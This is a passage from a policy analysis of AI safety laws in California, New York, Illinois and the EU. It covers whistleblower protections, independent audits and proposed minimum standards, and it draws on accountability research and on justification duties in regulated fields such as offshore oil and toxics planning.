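The biologist is in the most awkward position because a weak safety margin is not a violation, and it is hard to show that a score that may really be 61 creates a specific danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from coming forward, and points out that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. SB 53 thus protects employees more clearly when they expose a lie than when they expose a bad judgment, although a justification duty is supposed to reveal bad judgments.

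Other weaknesses affect even covered employees. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee who sues can win damages and legal fees. The statute does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a few people knew the facts. It also does not expressly protect an employee who warns the public directly.

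New York's legislature removed the whistleblower section from RAISE before passing the bill in 2025. The removal matters less to employees because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and reports of danger that involve no legal violation, and that it can apply when only one person is at risk. The biologist might therefore be safer reporting the margin in New York than in California. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and relatives as well as employees.

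### Independent researchers

Researchers and watchdog groups have the least access, but they have few ties to the companies, can publish what they find, and are good at noticing gaps. According to CalMatters (2025), a Stanford University group that scores companies on transparency found that only three of 13 regularly reported incidents, and that the average score had fallen over the year. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex likewise needed only public documents.

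None of these groups could catch the developer's error from a California transparency report, since the report does not have to mention the margin or the earlier retests. The Code helps researchers who want to test a model themselves. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules of responsible testing. A university group could then find that better prompting raises the score to 61 and publish that result, even though it could not read the Model Report.

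ARI argues that SB 53 lacks any systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That fairly describes how outsiders have detected problems so far. In 2026, legislators in several states tried to add more regular checks.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois was the first of these states to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the act requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. Like California and New York, Illinois requires a published framework and transparency reports. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill, adds in *These three states laid the foundation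 for third-party audits* that the act contains rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

The coalition compares this work to financial auditing, in which a firm stakes its reputation on a client's accounts. But financial auditors check a company's books against accounting standards that the company did not write. An AI auditor in Illinois would check against the statute's general duties and the developer's own framework. The auditor could establish that the developer ran the test, that the logs show 54 percent and that the committee met. If the framework sets no rule for the safety margin, the auditor has no standard for rejecting a margin of 4.9 points. The audit would make the record behind the decision more reliable, but the developer would still set the threshold and the margin and make the decision.

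California began by organizing the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the registry bill also set minimum standards for audits under any state statute. An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. One set would have tested whether a model met existing law, and the other whether it substantially exceeded it.

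These two laws prepare a market for audits but do not require a frontier developer to buy one. The developer still makes every judgment it made before, including whether to invite a verifier. If California defines an audit broadly, a university group that tests models could have to register. Virginia's legislature has asked a joint commission to recommend how the state should license such auditors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

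### Proposals for minimum standards

Nine days after signing the two audit bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft further safety recommendations, some of them taken from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the main recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

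In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which quotes only supporters, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, says the recommendations include mandatory embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could read the biologist's warning when it was written and see whether the company chose its margin before or after the test, whereas an annual auditor might arrive after both the message and the model were gone.

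Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report but noted that it leaves open who would select and pay the verifiers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this choice could determine whether verification works. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January.

In New York, a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, S10456, would take a similar approach to frameworks. It would give the state's AI office until 1 July 2028 to adopt minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics, civil society and developers, and review the standards every year. The wording resembles the ban on "unreasonable risk" that New York dropped from RAISE, but under S10456 an agency would specify the standard in advance and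 apply it to the company's framework instead of to each release.

The table compares the measures by what they would leave to the developer in the example.

| Measure | What outsiders would decide | What stays the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's 2026 law | Whether the company's conduct and records pass a yearly audit | The threshold, the margin and the release |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Who may verify or audit, and by what procedures | The same, plus whether to seek verification |
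| California's November recommendations | The baseline standards, whether the company meets them, and when to order a shutdown | How to meet the baseline, and how much further to go |
| New York's S10456 | The least that a framework must contain or achieve | Whether a particular model satisfies the framework |

The November Carnegie report proposes the smallest change to the division of responsibility. It supports SB 53's "trust but verify" approach and focuses on making the verification work. Developers would keep their discretion for now, and the evidence they disclose would help legislators decide later how much of that discretion to remove.

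### Whether standards would freeze immature methods

Opponents of fixed standards argue that nobody yet knows which methods the law should require. The Carnegie paper calls this an evidence dilemma, because a premature rule could entrench an ineffective policy, while waiting could expose society to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute argues for starting with disclosure for a similar reason. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he too said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and be able to evolve.

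The companies' experience supports the argument. Anthropic lengthened its first test interval, dropped its fixed safety buffer and found that its models passed most of its quick biology tests. If a state had required those tests by regulation in 2023, companies would now be using scarce specialists to produce results that mean little, and officials might treat a pass as proof of safety. An official certificate could make matters worse by giving a weak method the state's authority.

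This argument is much stronger against standards tied to a named test, such as a rule that a model must score below 60 percent on it, than against rules that still apply when the test changes. For example, a company could be required to set a safety margin large enough to cover the errors found in its previous tests, whatever it currently measures. That rule would also have caught the developer's mistake. Other lasting requirements might include having an outsider repeat the most important test, or recording the margin before seeing the score. Specialists would still disagree about how large the margin should be, but a company could no longer ignore its own past errors when setting it.

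The annual review that S10456 proposes would help keep such rules current if the office has staff who can tell when a method has stopped working. Writing good standards takes much the same expertise as judging a company's reasons, so a state that lacks people to judge reasons will also struggle to write standards. Delay is also a drawback, because under the bill's timetable New York's standards might not exist until July 2028. By then, a company that releases a model every four months would have made about five more release decisions under its own rules.

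## Experiments on people who must justify their judgments

In the worked example, the developer ignored three outside retests when it set its safety margin. An official might discover the mistake after release. A duty to justify the decision could also prevent the mistake, if people think harder about decisions they expect to explain. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability" and have studied its effects for more than four decades.

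Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, know something about the subject, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their answer than in the answer itself. Otherwise, people often agree with the audience or defend what they have already said.

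### Before and after taking a position

In an early experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder trial and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People in such experiments tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, reports that accountability reduced this bias only if people knew before they read the evidence that they would have to explain their verdict. Those who found out afterwards had already absorbed the evidence in a biased way.

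In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal participant, a conservative one, or one whose views they did not know. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

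Coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who considered only one side of capital punishment scored 1, and a person who also worried about executing the innocent scored 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written first | Position taken first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
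| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to justify themselves to a stranger whose views they didn't know raised the complexity of people's written reasoning by about half a point, but only if they wrote before committing to a position. It lowered complexity by a quarter of a point among people who had already taken a position, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right.

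All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, so advance warning alone did not prevent defensive thinking. But because half of them wrote nothing until they had chosen, the experiment can't show how carefully that half thought beforehand. They may have weighed both sides, chosen one and then written only in its favor. Tetlock and colleagues also measured how complex the thoughts were, not whether the opinions were correct.

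People who wrote first and knew their audience shifted their views towards the audience's. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 when they expected to meet a liberal and 4.4 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.8 when they answered to nobody. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that people sometimes shift deliberately and quickly return to their earlier views once the audience has gone, and sometimes shift without noticing.

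People may also defend an earlier choice through what they do next. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, participants divided money between two divisions of an invented company. Those who had personally backed a division that then did badly gave it the most new money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people and $20 million of imaginary money. Participants who had made the first choice themselves again gave the chosen division more, by roughly $2 million on average. But they still responded to evidence against their choice, giving the division $11.5 million after good results and $8.4 million, less than half of the total, after bad results.

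### Answering for the method or for the result

A company can judge its staff by how they reach a decision, which psychologists call process accountability, or by how the decision turns out, which is outcome accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in a 1996 paper, using tasks in which people estimated the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70 percent likely were true closer to 70 percent of the time. Those who expected to answer for their results showed no such improvement. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it adds pressure without guidance.

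Early research thus favored process accountability, but later studies found that its benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgment. Process accountability improved judgments when each piece counted separately, but this advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Release decisions often involve this kind of dependence. For example, a classifier that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests offers little protection if someone can steal the model and run it without the classifier.

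The largest experiment took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to answer for their process, their accuracy or both equally. Over ten months, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same training in forecasting. Process scores depended partly on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found a volunteer's written reasons.

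The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get that score.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
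|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59 percent |
| Both | 0.297 | 61 percent |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63 percent |

The gap between process and outcome accountability was modest, and by most measures it grew over time. Forecasters who answered to nobody did much worse, scoring 0.411. However, Chang and colleagues recruited that group differently and did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison is weak evidence that accountability itself helped.

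Process accountability did help the readers of the forecasts. Written reasons from the process group led other forecasters to change their estimates 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for reasons from the accuracy group. These changes usually improved accuracy, by about the same amount whichever group wrote the reasons. A duty to give reasons may therefore help readers more than writers. The Code loses much of this benefit by keeping Model Reports from other developers and outside researchers.

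### What later tests found

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When the experiments were separated by difficulty, people held accountable for outcomes did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and people held accountable for their process did better on simple tasks, by nearly one standard deviation.

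This fits the findings of de Langhe and the forecasting tournament, but both were among the nine experiments, so they don't independently confirm the result. Only three experiments counted as simple. One of them asked people to come up with ideas for new products, a task that two raters scored as zero on every measure of complexity. Other raters might well disagree. Results also varied widely within each group. The published table appears to contain a mistake too, since its rows add up to 1,362 participants while the paper reports 1,080. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact sizes deserve little weight.

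Other findings have not held up well. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that process accountability made people less likely to put more money into a failing project, while outcome accountability made them more likely to. Researchers who later followed the original procedure as closely as they could found no effect of either kind, and found none again when they used a stronger form of accountability and more participants. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (2023), Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt tested the claim that accountability makes people less afraid of losses. Neither process nor outcome accountability had an effect in their first two experiments.

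Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found that having to justify the judgment process affected neither the accuracy of people's judgments nor the strategies they used. Legislators who expect that a duty to explain will by itself improve a company's judgment are therefore relying on an effect that researchers cannot produce consistently, even in a laboratory.

### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

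Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about an unrelated choice. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students' ratings and those of trained experts was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and only 0.11 for those who did, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

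Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then base their choice on them. A student might mention that a jam is chunky, although chunkiness had little to do with how good it tasted. A safety team could similarly rely too much on a test score because it is easy to report, and too little on a specialist's sense that the model behaved oddly.

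The jam study only weakly supports a general rule against giving reasons. The MIT Press Reader notes that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they may have confused or forgotten the flavors. In an early version, five people gave their reasons for each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to prove much. Taste is also unusually hard to describe, whereas a safety team has logs and measurements that others can check. If the team cannot put a decision into words, nobody outside the company can review it.

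Accountability can also lead people to use too much information. In another 1989 study, Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details than people who did not. People preparing for an unknown critic try to leave nothing out, so a 200-page system card may not reflect better thinking than a short one.

### The legal duties and the experimental conditions

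Tetlock told Beck that only carefully designed forms of accountability have the effects people hope for. The table compares the conditions from the research with two of the legal duties, the EU Code's requirement to justify releasing a model and the states' requirement to justify a material change to a framework.

| Condition | EU Code: releasing a model | State laws: changing a framework |
|---|---|---|
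| People know beforehand that they must explain | Yes | Yes, if they expect the change to count as material |
| They write their reasons before committing themselves | Possible, but not required | Possible, but the reasons can follow up to 30 days later |
| They don't know the audience's view | Partly true for now | Varies, because the audience is the whole public |
| The audience is well informed | Partly, given the AI Office's small safety staff | Some readers are, but no official has to review the reasons |
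| They answer for how they decided | Yes, and for the conclusion | Only for why the rule changed |
| The person who decides also writes | Not required | Not required |

#### Timing

Both duties give companies advance warning, and the effect in the murder trial experiment depended on such warning. But a company can commit itself long before it must give its reasons. Suppose the developer in the example tells customers in January that it will release its model on 1 March. The staff who write the Model Report in late February are like Tetlock's participants who had already marked their answers. They know that they must explain the decision, but changing it would be expensive.

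The Code allows a better sequence, in which the developer could write its justification first, give it to the committee that decides on the release, and set the release date only after the committee agrees. The developer would send the AI Office much the same document either way, so officials would struggle to tell which sequence it had followed unless the drafts were dated.

Companies can write their reasons for a capability threshold even earlier, before they have a test score to defend. But a company that updates its framework after a test already knows the result when it writes its reasons. The state duty has the worst timing, because it lets a company release a model under the looser rule before explaining the change.

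#### The audience

Companies do not yet know how large a safety margin the AI Office will consider "appropriate", so they have some reason to prepare for several objections. This will change as officials comment on reports and companies learn which arguments officials accept. Clear guidance is fairer and makes compliance easier, but it also encourages companies to repeat arguments that were accepted before. Officials could keep some of the benefit of uncertainty by publishing their questions but not model answers, or by having outside experts with different views review the reports.

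Employees also answer to people inside the company, and they usually know what those people want. A biologist whose managers have announced a launch date can guess which conclusion the managers would prefer. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), which reports an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability did not always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information and could also lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to. This is a closer comparison than students discussing capital punishment, although a bad advertisement does much less harm than a bad AI release.

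A company that publishes its reasons faces readers who want different things. Investors may want a quick release, while safety researchers want longer testing. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) studied people accountable to audiences with conflicting views. Some worked out complex compromises, but others passed the decision to someone else, delayed it or tried to avoid it. A developer could do something similar by writing that it "relied on independent experts" without explaining why their findings were enough.

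#### Method, result and author

The penalties in the state laws mostly concern process, and the Code also focuses mainly on reasoning. If outcome accountability works better for complex decisions, both may rely on the less effective kind of accountability.

Still, no law could copy the forecasting tournament directly. About three times a month, the forecasters learned the result of a question, whereas the disasters these laws address should almost never happen. A company could release ten dangerous models without an accident and conclude that its judgment was good.

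Regulators could instead score the smaller predictions that a release depends on. A developer might predict in writing that an outside retest will give a score between 52 and 56 percent. If three retests in a row score above the predicted range, its staff have a record of errors that no explanation can remove. The Code already includes parts of this approach. It requires signatories to forecast when they will reach their next risk tier and to consider the accuracy of past assessments when setting their margins. In Chang and colleagues' study, the group held accountable for both process and accuracy did nearly as well as the group held accountable for accuracy alone, so regulators could get this benefit and still require written reasons.

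In nearly all of the experiments, the same person also made the judgment and explained it. In a company, executives may approve a release while a policy team writes the justification and lawyers edit it. The executives then need not work through the argument, and the writers must defend a decision they cannot change. None of the three texts requires the people who approve a release to write the reasons for it. The Code does require a company to describe how it made the decision. That description might reveal this division of labor, but only after the executives have decided.

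### From laboratories to companies

Tetlock's student participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on four political issues, and nothing they wrote could cost them money. An AI company has specialists and months of test data, and a release may bring it $50 million a week. It can make a far better case for a decision, good or bad, than a student can.

Some of these differences suggest that the experiments underestimate what a legal duty can do. The participants risked only awkwardness in front of a stranger, while a company that misleads officials risks a fine. Companies also make similar decisions repeatedly, so they have time to learn. In the forecasting tournament, the gap between the groups took time to develop.

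Commercial pressure probably has a larger effect in the other direction. The best results came from people who had no stake in the answer and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Staff preparing a release usually have neither advantage. Participants also did not write the rules for scoring their answers, whereas a developer sets its own threshold, selects many of its tests and writes the framework it will later claim to have followed.

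A developer could test some of these effects on its own staff. Release decisions are too rare for an experiment, but staff make many smaller judgments, such as whether a surprising test result needs another run. The developer could randomly assign half of its teams to write their reasons before deciding and the other half to write them afterwards, then have outsiders retest to see which group was right more often.

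## What justification duties did in other fields

For decades, governments have required federal agencies, listed companies, offshore oil operators and factories to justify or document their decisions. The evidence on what these requirements did is uneven, ranging from a statistical comparison of about 31,000 factories to an inquiry into one aircraft accident.

### Agencies that answer to courts

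When a US federal agency makes or repeals a rule, people harmed by the decision can usually ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The judges examine the reasons the agency gave at the time, rather than whether they would have made the same choice. The agency's lawyers may not supply better reasons later.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Two years earlier, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that nearly all manufacturers would choose belts that people could detach, so the rule would save few lives. The Supreme Court sent the decision back to the agency, finding that "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed requiring airbags alone and that it had too little evidence to assume people would detach the belts.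 In 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the requirement took effect.

Courts applying this test are better at catching omissions than at correcting judgments. The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* describes a study of more than 300 appeals court decisions from the 1990s involving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Judges were reluctant to overrule the agency on questions of degree, or on whether its data were better than its opponents'. A court reviewing the developer with the 54 percent score would therefore probably let the developer choose between a five-point and a ten-point margin, but would send back a decision that never mentioned the three outside retests. None of the three AI texts gives courts this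 role in release decisions.

#### What agencies did after losing

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, studied whether a court's ruling controls what an agency does next. They analyzed federal appeals court decisions from several years between 1965 and 1988, and traced what happened after courts sent cases back to agencies. Challengers ended up with a major change in the agency's position in about 40 percent of the cases sent back.

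The 40 percent figure does not isolate the duty's effect. Some agencies would have changed course anyway, for instance after an election, and Schuck and Elliott had no comparison group to show how many. Their cases also included individual disputes, which an agency can often reverse more easily than a national rule. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* looked only at rules that courts had sent back to agencies as arbitrary, and found that agencies eventually carried out their policies about 80 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible because an agency can change a rule substantially and still achieve its main aim.

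*Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) gives examples of how differently agencies respond when a court sends a decision back. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. The agency considered them, using data it mostly already had, and reached the same decision within a year. In another case, a court left flawed air pollution rules in force while the EPA reconsidered them and set no deadline, and the agency took fifteen years. The effect of sending a decision back therefore depends partly on whether the decision stays in force in the meantime. According to a Jotwell review of Emily Hammond Meazell's research on repeated litigation, agencies that return to court several times over the same issue do eventually respond to the judges' concerns.

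Court review may matter more before a decision than after it. William Pedersen, an EPA lawyer, wrote in 1975 that detailed review gave staff who cared about sound reasoning "a lever with which to move those who do not". In the worked example, the biologist who wanted two more weeks of testing had no such lever. With court review in prospect, the biologist could have told the executives that they would lose the release if they ignored the retests. But Pedersen was giving his impression from inside one agency, and nobody can count the bad decisions such arguments prevented.

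Some agencies also don't take the duty seriously. *The Administrative Law of Regulatory Slop and Strategy* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2019) documents many decisions from the first Trump administration that lacked required findings or reasons. One court halted work on the Keystone XL oil pipeline partly because the State Department had not explained why its earlier findings about the pipeline's effect on the climate were wrong. In 2019, President Trump issued a new permit himself, which avoided the problem because the law requiring agencies to give reasons does not bind the president. A duty to justify a change can stop an organization that ignores it, but only if nobody exempt from the duty can make the same decision.

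#### Whether review slows agencies down

Since the early 1990s, many American legal scholars have argued that court review "ossifies" rulemaking, meaning that agencies either spend years building a record that will survive any challenge or stop making rules altogether. The standard example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that court defeats in the 1970s drove the agency away from new safety standards and towards vehicle recalls, which judges were less likely to overturn.

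Coglianese's *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (2002) found much less evidence of a retreat from rulemaking than this literature assumed. NHTSA's car safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 484 in 1996, and their cost per car rose from at most about $200 before the agency's defeats in court to nearly $900 by 1984. Challengers took about 26 percent of EPA rules to court, or 35 percent of the most significant ones, rather than the 80 percent that scholars had often repeated.

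Coglianese combined figures from several studies to estimate how often judicial review blocks EPA rules. Out of 1,000 rules, about 260 would be challenged. Most of those disputes settle or otherwise end early, so judges would decide about 75. They would send back at most 38 rules, and about 5 of those would face a serious obstacle. Review would therefore block about 0.5 percent of rules. This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples, and it leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

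In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) addressed that problem by comparing rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued through public consultation between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years afterwards, and found that the department continued to issue historically large numbers of rules, relatively quickly. They concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and relatively weak. Defenders of the thesis reply that it concerns costly, contested rules, which make up a small part of Interior's work. That is a fair objection to generalizing from one department, but it also limits the thesis to a few rules.

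The strictness of the legal test may matter less than lawyers suppose. *Deference Realities* (2026) compared periods when courts had to give agencies' legal interpretations different degrees of deference, and found no consistent link between the deference required and how often agencies won. But win rates can hide an effect of stricter review, because an agency that expects it may write better rules or avoid risky ones.

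When an agency delays a safety rule, the public goes without protection. If an AI developer delayed a model, it would lose revenue and its customers would wait, but the public would avoid the model's risks for longer.

#### Analysis without a court behind it

US presidents have also required agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major rules. Courts did not enforce this requirement when Coglianese wrote, but economists at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviewed the analyses and could return a rule to the agency. Robert Hahn and colleagues checked the analyses behind nearly fifty health, safety and environmental rules. Agencies had put numbers on the costs and benefits of different options in only about a quarter of them, although their instructions called for this.

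The analyses did not clearly improve the rules either. Statistical studies found no significant effect on the rules' cost-effectiveness. A dozen case studies from the EPA suggested that the analysis had helped officials find cheaper policies, but Richard Morgenstern, who edited them, acknowledged that the agency might have made the same changes for other reasons. Few agencies had produced such analyses before the requirement, so researchers have no good earlier period to compare with.

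### Companies that explain themselves to shareholders

A company listed in London must follow each provision of the UK's corporate governance code or publicly explain why it does not. The code covers, for example, whether one person may be both chair and chief executive. Shareholders judge the explanation and can vote against the directors or sell their shares if they dislike it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, does not approve explanations.

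*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. More companies complied with the code over time, but those that didn't comply frequently gave standard explanations. Such an explanation might read, "The board considers the present arrangements appropriate for the company," which would fit almost any company and any departure from the code. In roughly one in six cases of non-compliance, the company gave no explanation. Arcot and colleagues attributed part of the problem to weak monitoring and enforcement.

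In related work on the same sample, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied fully. Better-run companies may write better explanations, so this doesn't show that writing them helped. But it suggests that shareholders who ignored the explanations missed useful information.

The FRC later tried to define an adequate explanation. After two meetings between companies and senior investors in December 2011, it published *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012). A good explanation would give the company's circumstances and a specific reason for the departure, describe what the company was doing about any added risk, and, if the departure was temporary, say when the company expected to comply. California and New York don't specify any of this for a developer that changes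 its framework.

By 2014, 94 percent of companies complied with all of the code's provisions or all but one or two (Hinks 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). The FRC nevertheless announced that it would scrutinize companies' explanations for not complying. In reviews published in 2020 and 2021, it still criticized formulaic reporting and explanations that gave no clear reason.

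The code therefore seems to have changed boards more than their reasoning. Many companies found it easier to comply than to explain, especially when some shareholders treated any departure as a fault. This effect requires an outside rule to comply with, and the EU Code has a few, such as its list of security measures. A developer explaining a change to its own framework under SB 53 has no such rule to adopt instead, so the effort of explaining only encourages it to leave the framework unchanged.

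### Safety cases at sea and in the air

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that some researchers now propose for AI. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. Operators had to show that they had identified the major hazards and controlled the risks, and they could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

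Offshore safety improved in the following years, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to safety cases in particular, because operators had begun refitting platforms before the regulations existed and responsibility for offshore safety moved to a new regulator at about the same time. Between 2004 and 2007, government inspectors still found widespread maintenance problems on platforms whose safety cases the regulator had accepted. In a review of safety cases for use in health care, Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

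The best-documented failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as the independent adviser.

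Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. People involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

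On paper, this safety case had an expert author, an expert customer and an expert reviewer, but all three expected the same answer. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other defects of such documents, including their length, obscure language, lack of input from operators and "audits of process only". An auditor who confirmed that BAE Systems had followed the agreed procedure could have missed the fuel and the duct.

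Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, lists the qualities the review wanted, including that the documents be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the organization that runs the equipment. The summary also notes that the armed forces had introduced their safety case rules only in 2002, so inexperience may explain part of the failure. An inquiry into a crash cannot show how often safety cases worked, because a hazard that engineers find and fix doesn't lead to an inquiry.

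### Factories that plan to use fewer toxic chemicals

From the late 1980s, 14 US states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, an early use of management-based regulation. Under the Massachusetts law of 1989, a factory has to study where it uses and releases the chemicals, identify ways to reduce them and estimate the costs. A state-certified planner must approve the plan. The factory keeps the full plan and sends the state a summary, and it does not have to carry out any of the reductions it identifies.

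Lori Bennear's 2007 study compared just over 31,000 factories in these states and elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect, using a federal database in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. Bennear estimated that factories under a planning law released about 30 percent less than they would have without it.

This is the strongest statistical evidence in any of the five cases that compulsory planning can change results, because Bennear could compare factories with and without the duty. But the effect was no longer detectable after about six years, perhaps because factories had made the cheap changes by then. States that passed these laws may also have differed from other states in ways the analysis did not account for. The factories reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a minimum amount. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated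 that up to 40 percent of an apparent decline in releases could have come from factories dropping below the reporting minimums.

A factory that wastes less solvent spends less on it, so planning could reveal savings that managers had overlooked. AI developers have fewer such opportunities. Better security may protect a developer's investment in a model, but longer tests and stricter classifiers mostly cost money and annoy customers. A developer could therefore complete an excellent plan and find no new savings.

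### Employers that audit their hiring software

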